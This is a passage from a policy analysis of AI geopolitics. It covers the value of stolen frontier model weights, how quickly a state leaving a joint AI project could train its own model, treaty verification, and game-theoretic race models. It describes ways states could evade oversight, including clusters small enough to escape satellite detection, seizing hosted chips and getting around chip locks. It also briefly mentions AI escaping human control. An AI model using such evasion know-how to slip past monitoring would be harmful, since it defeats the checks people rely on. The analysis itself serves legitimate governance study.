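The table assumes that open and closed models improve at the same rate. Epoch AI found that the gap between them had widened slightly since October 2025, but SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that open models were taking half as long to catch up with each generation. On some tests, a stolen closed model would already have kept its advantage only very briefly. Moonshot published K3's weights seven weeks after Fable 5 came out, and reported that K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, against 88.0% for Fable 5. Fable 5 was still well ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of hard academic questions, with 53.3% to K3's 43.5%.

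*AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage. That may be true compared with what Iran or North Korea could build, but it overstates the gain over what they could download. The main exception is hacking, where K3 did much worse than the best closed models. Six months with one of those closed models could be worth a lot of money to North Korea.

A state could also steal new weights every six months, which would keep it three months behind the frontier on average. That is closer than any state outside the United States and China has come by itself. But the state would have to succeed every time, and each theft would give the developer another chance to notice and improve its defences.

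Stolen weights would keep their value much longer under an agreement to slow AI development. If its members stopped training better models and stopped publishing weights, the stolen model might remain one of the best in the world for years.

### Could a stolen model do the research?

The best argument for theft is that a stolen model could help build its successor. AI agents already do much of the daily work at the leading developers, and no company would be able to monitor a stolen copy for distillation or limit its use in AI research. A few thousand agents could supply much of the engineering skill that Russia and Iran lack. They might also work out some of the methods not included with the weights.

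Agents also need chips, and they are using more of them. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently been doubling about every month.

Suppose Russia has 40,000 H100s, the top of the estimated range. Without a stolen model, the one-model programme described earlier would take 12 to 29 months. If a tenth of the chips ran 1,000 to 5,000 research agents based on a stolen model, and the agents chose experiments well enough to halve the number needed, the programme would take 8 to 17 months. If the agents needed half the chips, it would take 15 to 31 months, which is longer than without them.

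Saving several months would be substantial, but the programme would still end with a model trained on 10^26 FLOP. Outside guesses put Fable 5's training compute at three to thirteen times that amount. Unless the agents also found much better methods, Russia would have spent a year building a worse model than the one it stole. It would do better to train the stolen model further, as DeepSeek did with V4 Pro.

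Russia's rivals would be doing the same with newer agents and far more chips. If OpenAI still used half its compute for research at the end of 2025, it had about 850,000 H100-equivalents for research, some 24 times what Russia would have left after running its agents. The gap is widening, because OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Old chips are at a particular disadvantage for running agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

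Stolen weights would be more useful to a state with many modern chips and a weak research programme, which describes the Emirates better than Russia. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could run about a million agents on a 10-trillion-parameter model. But the Emirates can already buy access to such models, and stealing one would put their chip supply at risk.

The argument is also stronger if the leaders have agreed to stop, because Russia would no longer have to keep up with OpenAI's 850,000 chips. Even slow research with a stolen model could eventually put Russia ahead of the members of the agreement.

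## How quickly could a member that left a joint project build its own frontier model?

A member with 100,000 H100-equivalents on its territory and staff who knew the project's methods could train a model with 10^26 FLOP two to three months after deciding to leave. A member that had sent staff but hosted no chips would need six months to three years, or much longer if nobody would sell it chips.

### Breakout time

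Arms-control specialists call this interval breakout time. In nuclear policy, it is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to build it. Before the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two to three months. The deal aimed to keep it at a year or more for at least ten years, so that other governments would have time to notice a violation, agree on a response and carry it out. Under the deal, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and sent nearly all of its enriched uranium abroad.

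The extra time did not last. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019, and by early 2023 a senior Pentagon official put Iran's breakout time at about twelve days.

Scher and colleagues apply the term to AI, using it to mean the time a group would take to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, once it starts trying. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, so it is easier to calculate the time needed to complete a training run of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP.

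The nuclear comparison fails in some important ways. Weapons-grade uranium has very few civilian uses, so a state that gives it up loses little besides the ability to build weapons. But a data centre that can train a frontier model can also run models that write software and answer questions for paying customers, so members will want to keep the machines that make breakout fast.

Knowledge is also harder to control than uranium. Inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and watch it leave the country, but nobody can take back what engineers have learned. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a joint British, Dutch and West German enrichment project, and took its centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan then spent about a decade building a plant and enriching enough uranium for a bomb. If an engineer returned from a joint AI project to a country that already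 had many AI chips, the equivalent of that plant would already be running.

Finally, the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, unlike the uranium needed for a bomb. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year.

### Which parts of the work are already done?

A state needs chips, a site to run them at, staff who know the methods, and time for experiments and the final training run. The table gives estimates of how long these would take from three starting positions, assuming 100,000 H100-equivalents in each case.

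| Part of the work | Outsider starting from nothing | Member that sent staff but hosts no chips | Member that sent staff and hosts the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and site | 4–34 months, if it can buy the chips | 4–34 months, if it can buy the chips | done |
| Staff and methods | several hundred people to recruit | done | done |
| Experiments | 4–10 months | 1–2 months | 1–2 months |
| Final run of 10^26 FLOP | 1 month | 1 month | 1 month |
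| Total | 9–45 months | 6–37 months | 2–3 months |

Getting the chips and site ready has taken anywhere from 122 days, for xAI's Colossus 1, to 34 months, for Huawei at Horinger. A state that had just left a joint project would probably be nearer the slow end, because its former partners make most of the equipment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that chips can take weeks or months to start working after delivery. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that getting power to a site quickly matters more to a data centre's returns than energy prices or tax incentives.

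The estimate for the outsider's experiments is based on the spending ratios that Denain and Wu found. The estimate of one to two months for a former member is a guess. Its engineers would already know which ideas work but would still have to adapt the project's methods to their own cluster and test them.

A few dozen people could account for most of this difference. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. They cite the head of Amazon's AGI laboratory, who said in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget. If a member sent 30 good engineers to the project for two years, they might add substantially to that group when they returned.

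A state that hosted the chips but had sent no staff would be in between. It would first have to recruit a team. With 100,000 H100-equivalents, the experiments and the final run would then take five to eleven months. The Emirates are closest to this position today.

### How long the training takes

At the 35% utilisation assumed earlier, 100,000 H100-equivalents complete about 3.5 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second. Dividing the number of operations in a training run by this rate gives its length in seconds.

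| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 33 days | 9 years | 90 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000,000 | under an hour | 3 days | 33 days |

The shortest times are theoretical because a developer could not spread such a small run efficiently over so many chips. The longest are also theoretical because nobody would start a nine-year run when better methods would soon make it unnecessary. If methods improve threefold each year, a run that would take 10,000 chips 11 months now could take them 37 days two years from now.

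Single inventions can have a larger effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven, so they would ban research into more efficient training as well as large training runs. Without a ban on that research, a member's breakout time would shrink even if it never acquired another chip.

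### Breakout time during a pause

Breakout time also shrinks if members stop training better models but keep buying chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind it. A follower that cheated from the first day would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader paused. It would take longer than six months because most of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and there is less left to learn as the gap closes.

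In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months during the pause. Quadrupling research compute doubles research speed, so the follower's research speed doubles every year. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that waited two years would take 5.7 months.

This makes the agreement more expensive to enforce. Suppose inspectors would detect a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the other side has w months in which a response would still help. The chance of detecting the programme in time is then 1 − e^(−m × w). With the gains and losses Gan assumes, cheating stops being worthwhile once that chance reaches 32%, so m has to double whenever w halves. In the example, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once w drops below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19 of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring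 would delay that point until month 32.

Gan presents these numbers as an illustration, and the result depends on the assumption that a temporary lead is decisive. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower cheats from the start and passes the frozen frontier. The leader does nothing for three years but still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the dates. A limit on training alone lets breakout time fall, and a limit on new chips would slow that decline.

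Gan's paper partly tests Plan A, a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In the group's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if such a deal collapsed, AI could improve much faster than it would have without one, because everyone could start using the idle chips at once. Forethought considers this a small drawback for someone who already thinks disaster is nearly certain, but a large one for someone who puts the chance of disaster at 10% and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual.

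### The limits in Scher and colleagues' draft

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and backs up the ban with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. They calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a run of that size, assuming faster 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. The agreement sets a stricter limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, because a cheat could otherwise start from one with public weights. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public.

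Members would have 120 days to register their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities. They would also have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips. But the draft does not limit how many chips a member can keep in those facilities. A state that expelled the inspectors could use all the chips there, and 100,000 chips could pass the 10^24 limit in a working day.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They write that if members dismantled existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might take "a decade or more" to build what it needed, but that with the chips still in place, it might succeed before anyone could stop it. Their proposal would still keep the chips, because people could go on using today's AI and because they expect inspections and a willingness to enforce the rules to be enough.

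That choice cuts the time a departing member would need from a decade to a few months. It is probably still the right choice for a treaty that needs signatures, because few governments would agree to scrap most of their AI industry. Other provisions in the draft are meant to recover some of that time. The governing council, initially the United States and China, could cap the world's annual production of AI chips. Every transfer of chip-making equipment would also need the council's approval, in case a country joined, built up a chip industry and then left.

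Scher and colleagues would require a member to give 12 months' notice before leaving, to allow time to disarm it. During that year, the member would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond the precedents they found. Finke recommends only four months' notice, so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of an outsider. That is near the short end of the 86 agreements in a study Finke cites.

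Only a state that follows the exit procedure would give up its chips this way. In January 2003 North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect the next day, although the treaty requires three months' notice. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal, but North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006. For such cases, the draft allows members to use sabotage or military force as a last resort.

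### Seizing someone else's chips

The chips in a country often belong to a foreign company, and Epoch AI points out that even OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. A joint project could also own chips hosted in a Gulf state, though that state's police would still control the building.

Russia's seizure of foreign aircraft is a useful precedent. After Western sanctions ended their leases in 2022, Russian airlines kept more than 400 foreign-owned planes worth about $10 billion. The manufacturers stopped supplying parts and support, but most of the planes kept flying, using parts taken from other aircraft or bought through intermediaries.

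A host that seized AI chips would face three kinds of retaliation. The operator could immediately lock it out of the software and delete the keys to any encrypted model weights. This would protect the weights but would not disable most of today's chips. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switches. Engineers with physical access to the machines could probably install other software within weeks.

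The loss of spare parts would have little effect on the first model. At the fault rate Meta reported for Llama 3, less than 1% of the chips would have a hardware fault during a 33-day run, and about 8% during an 11-month run. The lack of updates and repairs would matter more in later years, when the state tried to train a second or third model on ageing machines.

Losing the people who run the data centre could cause a longer delay. If foreign engineers operated the cluster and went home, the host would need others who could keep 100,000 chips working together. For the Emirates, replacing them might add more time than any hardware problem.

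A joint project could also make hosted chips less useful for training by connecting them with slow cables, as Scher and colleagues suggest. Such cables are good enough for running models but not for ordinary large-scale training, so the host would have to obtain and install a new network before using the chips that way. This protection will weaken if training methods that need little communication between chips, such as Decoupled DiLoCo, turn out to work at the frontier. The draft would restrict research into these methods.

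### How small a cluster can inspectors find?

A member might also build its own frontier model in secret before it leaves. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which it equates with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are much less likely to find smaller ones. The threshold comes from a single public study, in which a computer program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

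Ten megawatts would power only about 5,000 H100s, by the calculation used earlier for a newcomer's site, or enough of the newer chips at Colossus 2 to match about 8,500 H100s. Chips' computing per watt has been growing about 1.4-fold a year, so a site with the same power could hold roughly twice as much compute in two years.

This detection limit is low enough for some agreements but far too high for others. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 11 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, which gives informants and other intelligence sources time to expose it. The same cluster could pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP in three days, and a cluster of 1,000 could pass it in about a month. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a cluster of that size.

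Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that inspectors can't fully rule out larger sites hidden by a determined state, although a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide. Sales records provide a second check. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million have known owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest. That would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for, which is broadly consistent with the number smuggled into China. A million is therefore a very loose upper limit on how many chips one state could have hidden.

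The AI Futures Project estimates that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of succeeding under Plan A, since it would have to both stay hidden and make fast progress. A reader of the group's blog replied that China might cheat anyway, because the deal would slow the United States even if the secret project failed. Plan A would slow China's declared programme too, so this is a good reason to cheat only if the penalty for getting caught is small.

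### Three ways to lengthen breakout

The most effective remedy is to keep large clusters out of countries that might leave. A member that left without chips would again face the timetable of six months to three years, and its former partners could refuse to supply them.

Plan A applies this idea to the United States and China. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that either government would eventually be able to halt the chips at any time. A chip that stops unless it receives permission is harder to steal than one that waits for a shutdown command, because a thief can't keep it running by cutting its connection.

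Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that Mongolia and Canada are sovereign countries with their own interests. Friedman also warns that data centres placed where a rival can destroy them would be "economic hostages" that might be seized, sabotaged or bombed during a false alarm. Electricity is a practical problem too, because Mongolia's whole system has a capacity of less than 2 gigawatts, not much more than one of today's largest AI sites needs.

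No version of the locks is secure enough yet for governments to trust. Scher and colleagues expect secure versions to take two to five years to develop, and warn that owners could probably get around current technology. Until then, the safety of chips in another country's territory would depend on the host keeping its promises.

A joint project also has to decide who holds its model weights. A departing member with a copy could use that model immediately and start training a successor from it. Forethought's plan to split the encrypted weights among the founders would prevent any one of them from leaving with a working copy. The members would then have to use the model remotely, while it ran at a few well-guarded sites. That would bring back the problem that many middle powers want to escape, since whoever ran those sites could cut them off, as the American government did to Anthropic's foreign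 customers in June 2026.

Penalties for leaving are the easiest remedy to write into a treaty, but they work slowly. A former member would lose access to new chips and the project's models, and probably some of its trade. These losses would not stop a training run that takes 33 days. The threat should work fairly well on the Emirates, as long as they need new chips every year. It would have less effect on Russia, which already faces most of these penalties, or on any government that wanted just one dangerous system.

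To get the one-year margin that the Iran deal aimed for, a joint project could let each member keep about 9,000 H100-equivalents, which would need a full year for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE alone will hold about 28 times as many. The limit would have to fall to about 3,000 after a year and 1,000 after two, unless the members also managed to stop progress in training methods. The United States and China have so many chips that only dismantling them, moving them abroad or fitting them with trustworthy locks would give the others a year's warning.

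## How far behind must an outsider be before others stop racing against it?

An outsider that is a year or more behind gives the leaders no good reason to race if they only want to pause for a few months. During a pause of several years, the stronger outsiders could probably catch up unless they lost access to new chips and methods. The lag needed also depends on what the leaders fear from the outsider and how well they can judge its progress.

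### The basic race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

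Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. If it let the leader win, it would expect s × (1 − e). These are equal when:

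s = Δ ÷ e

At this level of safety, the second team gains nothing by cutting corners. The leader can therefore take every precaution if its lead is at least e.

Suppose that enmity is at its maximum and that dropping every precaution would save a developer 12 months, a round number chosen for illustration. A leader seven months ahead would choose a safety level of 0.58 and accept a 42% chance of disaster, while a leader 14 months ahead would take no risk. Chinese developers are currently about seven months behind, and middle-power developers about 14. In this model, a joint project that included China could therefore be much more careful than the United States can be alone.

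When capabilities are public, the leader's choice depends only on the second-ranked team, so a third team far behind makes no difference. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ ÷ (e × n), where n is the number of teams. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams would take every precaution, but adding a third would reduce everyone's safety to two-thirds. In this model, a weak outsider therefore does no harm if everyone knows it is weak, but an outsider whose strength is unknown makes all the others less careful.

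Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information usually increases the danger. With two teams and the same values of μ and e, the risk of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing, 33% if each knows only its own capability, and 42% if everything is public. These figures are averages over all possible races. The danger comes from the close ones, and knowing that a rival is far behind makes the leader safer.

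### What later models change

The 2013 model assumes that a disaster hurts every competitor equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. In the baseline model of *To regulate or not* (2019), the risk falls only on developers that skip precautions, so an outsider's recklessness would mostly harm the outsider itself. The 2013 assumption is better suited to an AI that escapes human control, and the 2019 assumption to a product that fails its customers.

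*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is bleaker, concluding that players may race however large the catastrophe would be. Waiting offers little protection because a disaster caused by a rival who goes ahead would also hit those who waited. But the pressure to race comes from the fear of finishing second, and a rival that is years from finishing should cause little of that fear.

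Fudenberg and Koh (2026) note in *Racing to Ruin* that the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once and can't respond to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms keep advancing until each decides to stop for good, and the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. Each firm weighs the percentage by which further development would raise its profits against the chance of causing a disaster.

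In the model's leading example, the firms divide a prize according to how advanced they are. Under the formula for this split, a firm's percentage gain from going further is proportional to the share its rival still holds. An equal rival holds 50%. A leader whose rival holds 5% would gain a tenth as much, so it would stop at a tenth of the disaster risk it would accept against an equal rival. In this model, the incentive to race fades gradually as a rival falls behind and doesn't disappear at any particular lag.

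Information is also more helpful here than in the 2013 model. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If the news takes too long to arrive, both may race until disaster strikes, and they certainly will if each has little trust that the other is rational enough to stop. Faster detection can do harm when trust is moderate, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both firms advance at the same speed, so these results apply better to the United States and China than to Russia or India.

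### From a compute gap to a lag

The lag depends on how much less compute the outsider has and how fast better methods reduce the compute needed:

L = ln(R) ÷ ln(a)

L is the lag in years, R is the leader's compute divided by the outsider's, and a is the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year.

Estimates of a vary a lot. The factors of 2.8 and 3 mentioned earlier are well within the range of 1.8 to 5.3 that Epoch AI researchers gave in 2024, and some later estimates are around six.

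Without adding any chips, a state with 1% of the leader's current compute would reach today's frontier in about 4.2 years if the factor is three, or about 2.6 years if it is six. The last two columns of the table are for a state that keeps the same share of the leader's compute while the leader's compute triples every year.

| Outsider's share of the leader's compute | Fixed stock, a = 3 | Fixed stock, a = 6 | Stock triples yearly, a = 3 | Stock triples yearly, a = 6 |
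|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
| 1% | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 0.1% | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years | 2.4 years |

The most important assumption is that the leader's methods spread to the outsider. If none spread, and the state's own researchers could cut the compute needed by a factor of only 1.5 a year, a state with a fixed stock of 1% would need more than 11 years.

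The formula also assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that some methods, such as the transformer, save more compute at larger scales and so favour the leaders. Copying also takes time. A small academic team needed seven months to nearly reproduce AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for a new training run.

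Chinese developers have been much closer to the frontier than the formula implies. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI used ten times as much for o1. The formula gives a lag of 15 to 25 months for a tenfold gap in compute, but R1 came out four months after the first version of o1. That may be an extreme case, because reasoning improved models far more than most new methods do.

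A more recent example is Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's capabilities index in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150.0. Moonshot used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and a speculative estimate for GPT-5 is eleven times that.

Distillation probably explains part of the difference. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. If it cut that compute by a factor of five, a tenfold gap would shrink to twofold and the lag to between five and eight months, close to what independent testers find. The same reduction would shorten the lag for a state with a fixed 1% of the leader's compute to between 1.7 and 2.7 years, as long as the leaders let outsiders use their models.

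### How far behind are followers today?

Estimates of the lag depend on who chooses the tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on problems in mathematics, science, software, hacking and abstract reasoning, some of which it keeps private. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a problem depends on the model's ability minus the problem's difficulty, and it estimates both from the results. To measure a model's lag, it then finds when the best American models reached the same ability.

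CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only two months behind. Much of the difference comes from private tests. V4 Pro came within three points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on three mathematics contests, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about six months behind the frontier overall and four months behind on cyber tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks on whole networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the simulated attacks. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

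The table puts these results beside the middle-power lags estimated earlier.

| Follower | Period or release date | Lag | Source of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, overall | average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight models, overall | January–May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, overall | June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
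| GLM-5.2, cyber | June 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Mistral 4 Large (France), one test | November 2026 | up to 9 months | Sber |
| GigaChat 4 (Russia) | November 2026 | 9–16 months | its developer |
| K-EXAONE (South Korea) | around the end of 2025 | 11–14 months | its developer |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | February 2026 | 13–16 months | its developer |

The last three lags rely on tests the developers chose themselves. If those tests favored their models as much as DeepSeek's did, the true lags would be around six months longer. All the figures compare released models, and an American company may have a better one it hasn't released.

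China may now be falling further behind. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Z.ai has missed the planned November release of its next flagship, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. America's November rule on renting chips could delay it further. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Such delays would also slow middle powers that copy Chinese models.

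### A lag is a budget of time

A follower can stay 14 months behind for years while the leaders keep moving at full speed. Once the leaders slow down, the lag shrinks every month, and the months they use up are no longer available for a later slowdown.

If v is the leaders' speed as a fraction of normal and f is the follower's, the time before the follower catches up is:

T = L ÷ (f − v)

A follower 14 months behind and moving at its normal speed would catch up in 14 months if the leaders stopped, or in 28 months if they continued at half speed.

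The follower would probably slow down too, because it would have fewer new methods and models to copy. If its speed also fell by half, it would need 28 months to catch leaders who had stopped, and it would never catch leaders who continued at half speed. An agreement to slow down might last much longer than an agreement to stop, if its members kept their methods and models to themselves.

Scher and colleagues' guess of about six months for an American pause fits the measured lags well. Their guess of a couple of years for an American-Chinese pause seems long, given that the strongest middle powers lag by only 9 to 16 months. But those countries got that close by learning from leaders who were still publishing papers, selling access and releasing weights. If all that stopped, two years is plausible, but a cautious government should plan for about one.

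Catching up takes longer than measured lags suggest for another reason. A measured lag is the time since the frontier had the follower's present score, but during a pause what matters is how long the follower needs to reach the frontier's present score. In May 2026, for example, open-weight models trailed by four months, but at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, they would have needed about seven months to close the gap in scores.

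The leaders would also have to keep part of their lead in reserve. If they were 14 months ahead and needed four months to notice an outsider catching up and restart their own programme, they could pause for only ten. They would want to pause soon after a model shows new dangers, when safety researchers would have something concrete to study. Pausing too early would use up the lead before anyone knew what to fix.

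### Arriving late can still be dangerous

An outsider's lag behind the leader is the right measure if the danger comes from whoever builds the most advanced AI first, but not if it comes from a fixed capability, such as breaking into hospital computers. An outsider that gets such a capability two years late can still use it.

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, GLM-5.3 could use such fixes for the Firefox browser to work out the original flaws and exploit them, for about $1,000 per release attacked. The model was then six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capabilities, but it could still be used to attack Firefox users who hadn't received the update.

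Some capabilities also spread to people with very few chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched frontier models from a year or less earlier.

For such a capability, an outsider must be at least as far behind as the time defenders need to prepare. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A few months may be enough for a browser company that can update its users' software automatically. Biological defences take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines were authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, and took much longer to reach most of the world. An outsider seven months behind on biological weapons would be far too close, even if it had no chance of overtaking the leaders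 in general capability.

People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone, no matter who builds it, think no finite lag is enough. In their view, an outsider that is ten years behind gives the others ten years to solve the problem or stop the outsider.

### What if AI speeds up research?

A lag of a few months could become a large gap in capability if AI systems took over most AI research. Suppose AI agents made a leader's research four times as fast, and a follower six months behind got the same speedup six months later. The lag would still be six months, but in that time the leader would have made what is now two years of progress. On Epoch AI's index, the gap would grow from 7 points to 28, about the distance between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

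A real follower would probably do worse, because it would have fewer chips to run its agents on. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that such gains were perhaps noticeable but would probably become much more important within a few years, and that they could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same.

If a lead of a few months might become decisive, the United States and China have more reason to race each other. They have less reason to race a distant outsider, because a state a year behind is even less of a threat if the leaders are about to pull away.

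If the leaders paused, an outsider whose research became four times as fast could close a 14-month gap in three and a half months. It would first have to use its own chips to build AI agents capable of that speedup, and the leaders could restart with more chips and perhaps better agents. But the leaders would have much less time to notice and react than today's lags suggest, so they should not plan a pause as long as their lead on the assumption that the outsider will keep progressing at its present speed.

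### Misjudged rivals

Leaders respond to the lag they think exists, which may differ greatly from the real one. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets could have 100 such missiles around 1960 and 500 a year or two later. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign.

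Photographs from the first spy satellites helped the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 by September 1961. Historians now put the number at about four. The United States had been ahead all along, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 41 submarines carrying Polaris missiles. The mistaken forecasts made a large build-up much easier to justify, though the Air Force and its supporters in Congress, who had wanted even more, were also a cause.

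People could easily make a similar mistake about AI, because a gap of a few percentage points can represent many months of progress when both models are close to the top of the scale. Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford's annual index that the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart, which its summary described as near parity.

The two measurements of DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much misjudging a lead could matter. In the 2013 race model, if enmity is at its maximum and dropping all precautions saves 12 months, a leader eight months ahead would accept a 33% risk of disaster. If that leader trusted DeepSeek's choice of tests and thought it was only two months ahead, it would accept an 83% risk. The real risks are unknown, but underestimating a lead clearly pushes the leader to accept more risk, and companies that want subsidies or lighter regulation have a reason to make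 their rivals look close.

Leaders can also underestimate a rival. Before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the CIA thought the most likely date was mid-1953. Testers can measure only the models they can access, so they could easily miss a secret programme. Inspections would reduce both kinds of error, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, fast and reliable news that a rival has decided to stop allows the other side to stop too.

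### Are weak outsiders mainly an excuse?

Critics of the race suspect that weak outsiders are mostly an excuse for developers who want to continue anyway. The history of the Manhattan Project gives them some support. Fear of a German bomb was a major reason for starting the project, but in late 1944 American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was not close to building one. The work continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left because the German threat had gone.

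AI developers make similar arguments about their competitors. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably support a pause if everyone else paused too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Elon Musk has suggested that he is in the race because others would build superintelligence without him, according to Scher and colleagues. Each of these companies has at least two close rivals in its own country, so a state that is far behind adds very little to the pressure on them to race.

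*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's own interest. It disputes the view that states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that supporters of this view overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too. If this is right, a government that races because of a weak outsider may lead that outsider to start a programme it would not otherwise have wanted.

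The best reply is that outsiders become important when the leaders stop. China is the United States' obvious rival today, but if both countries paused, the next most advanced state would determine how long the pause could last. A government that signed a ten-year agreement and ignored the states outside it could be overtaken by one of them in the third year. It might also have little warning, because an outsider could get ahead by stealing a model instead of developing one.

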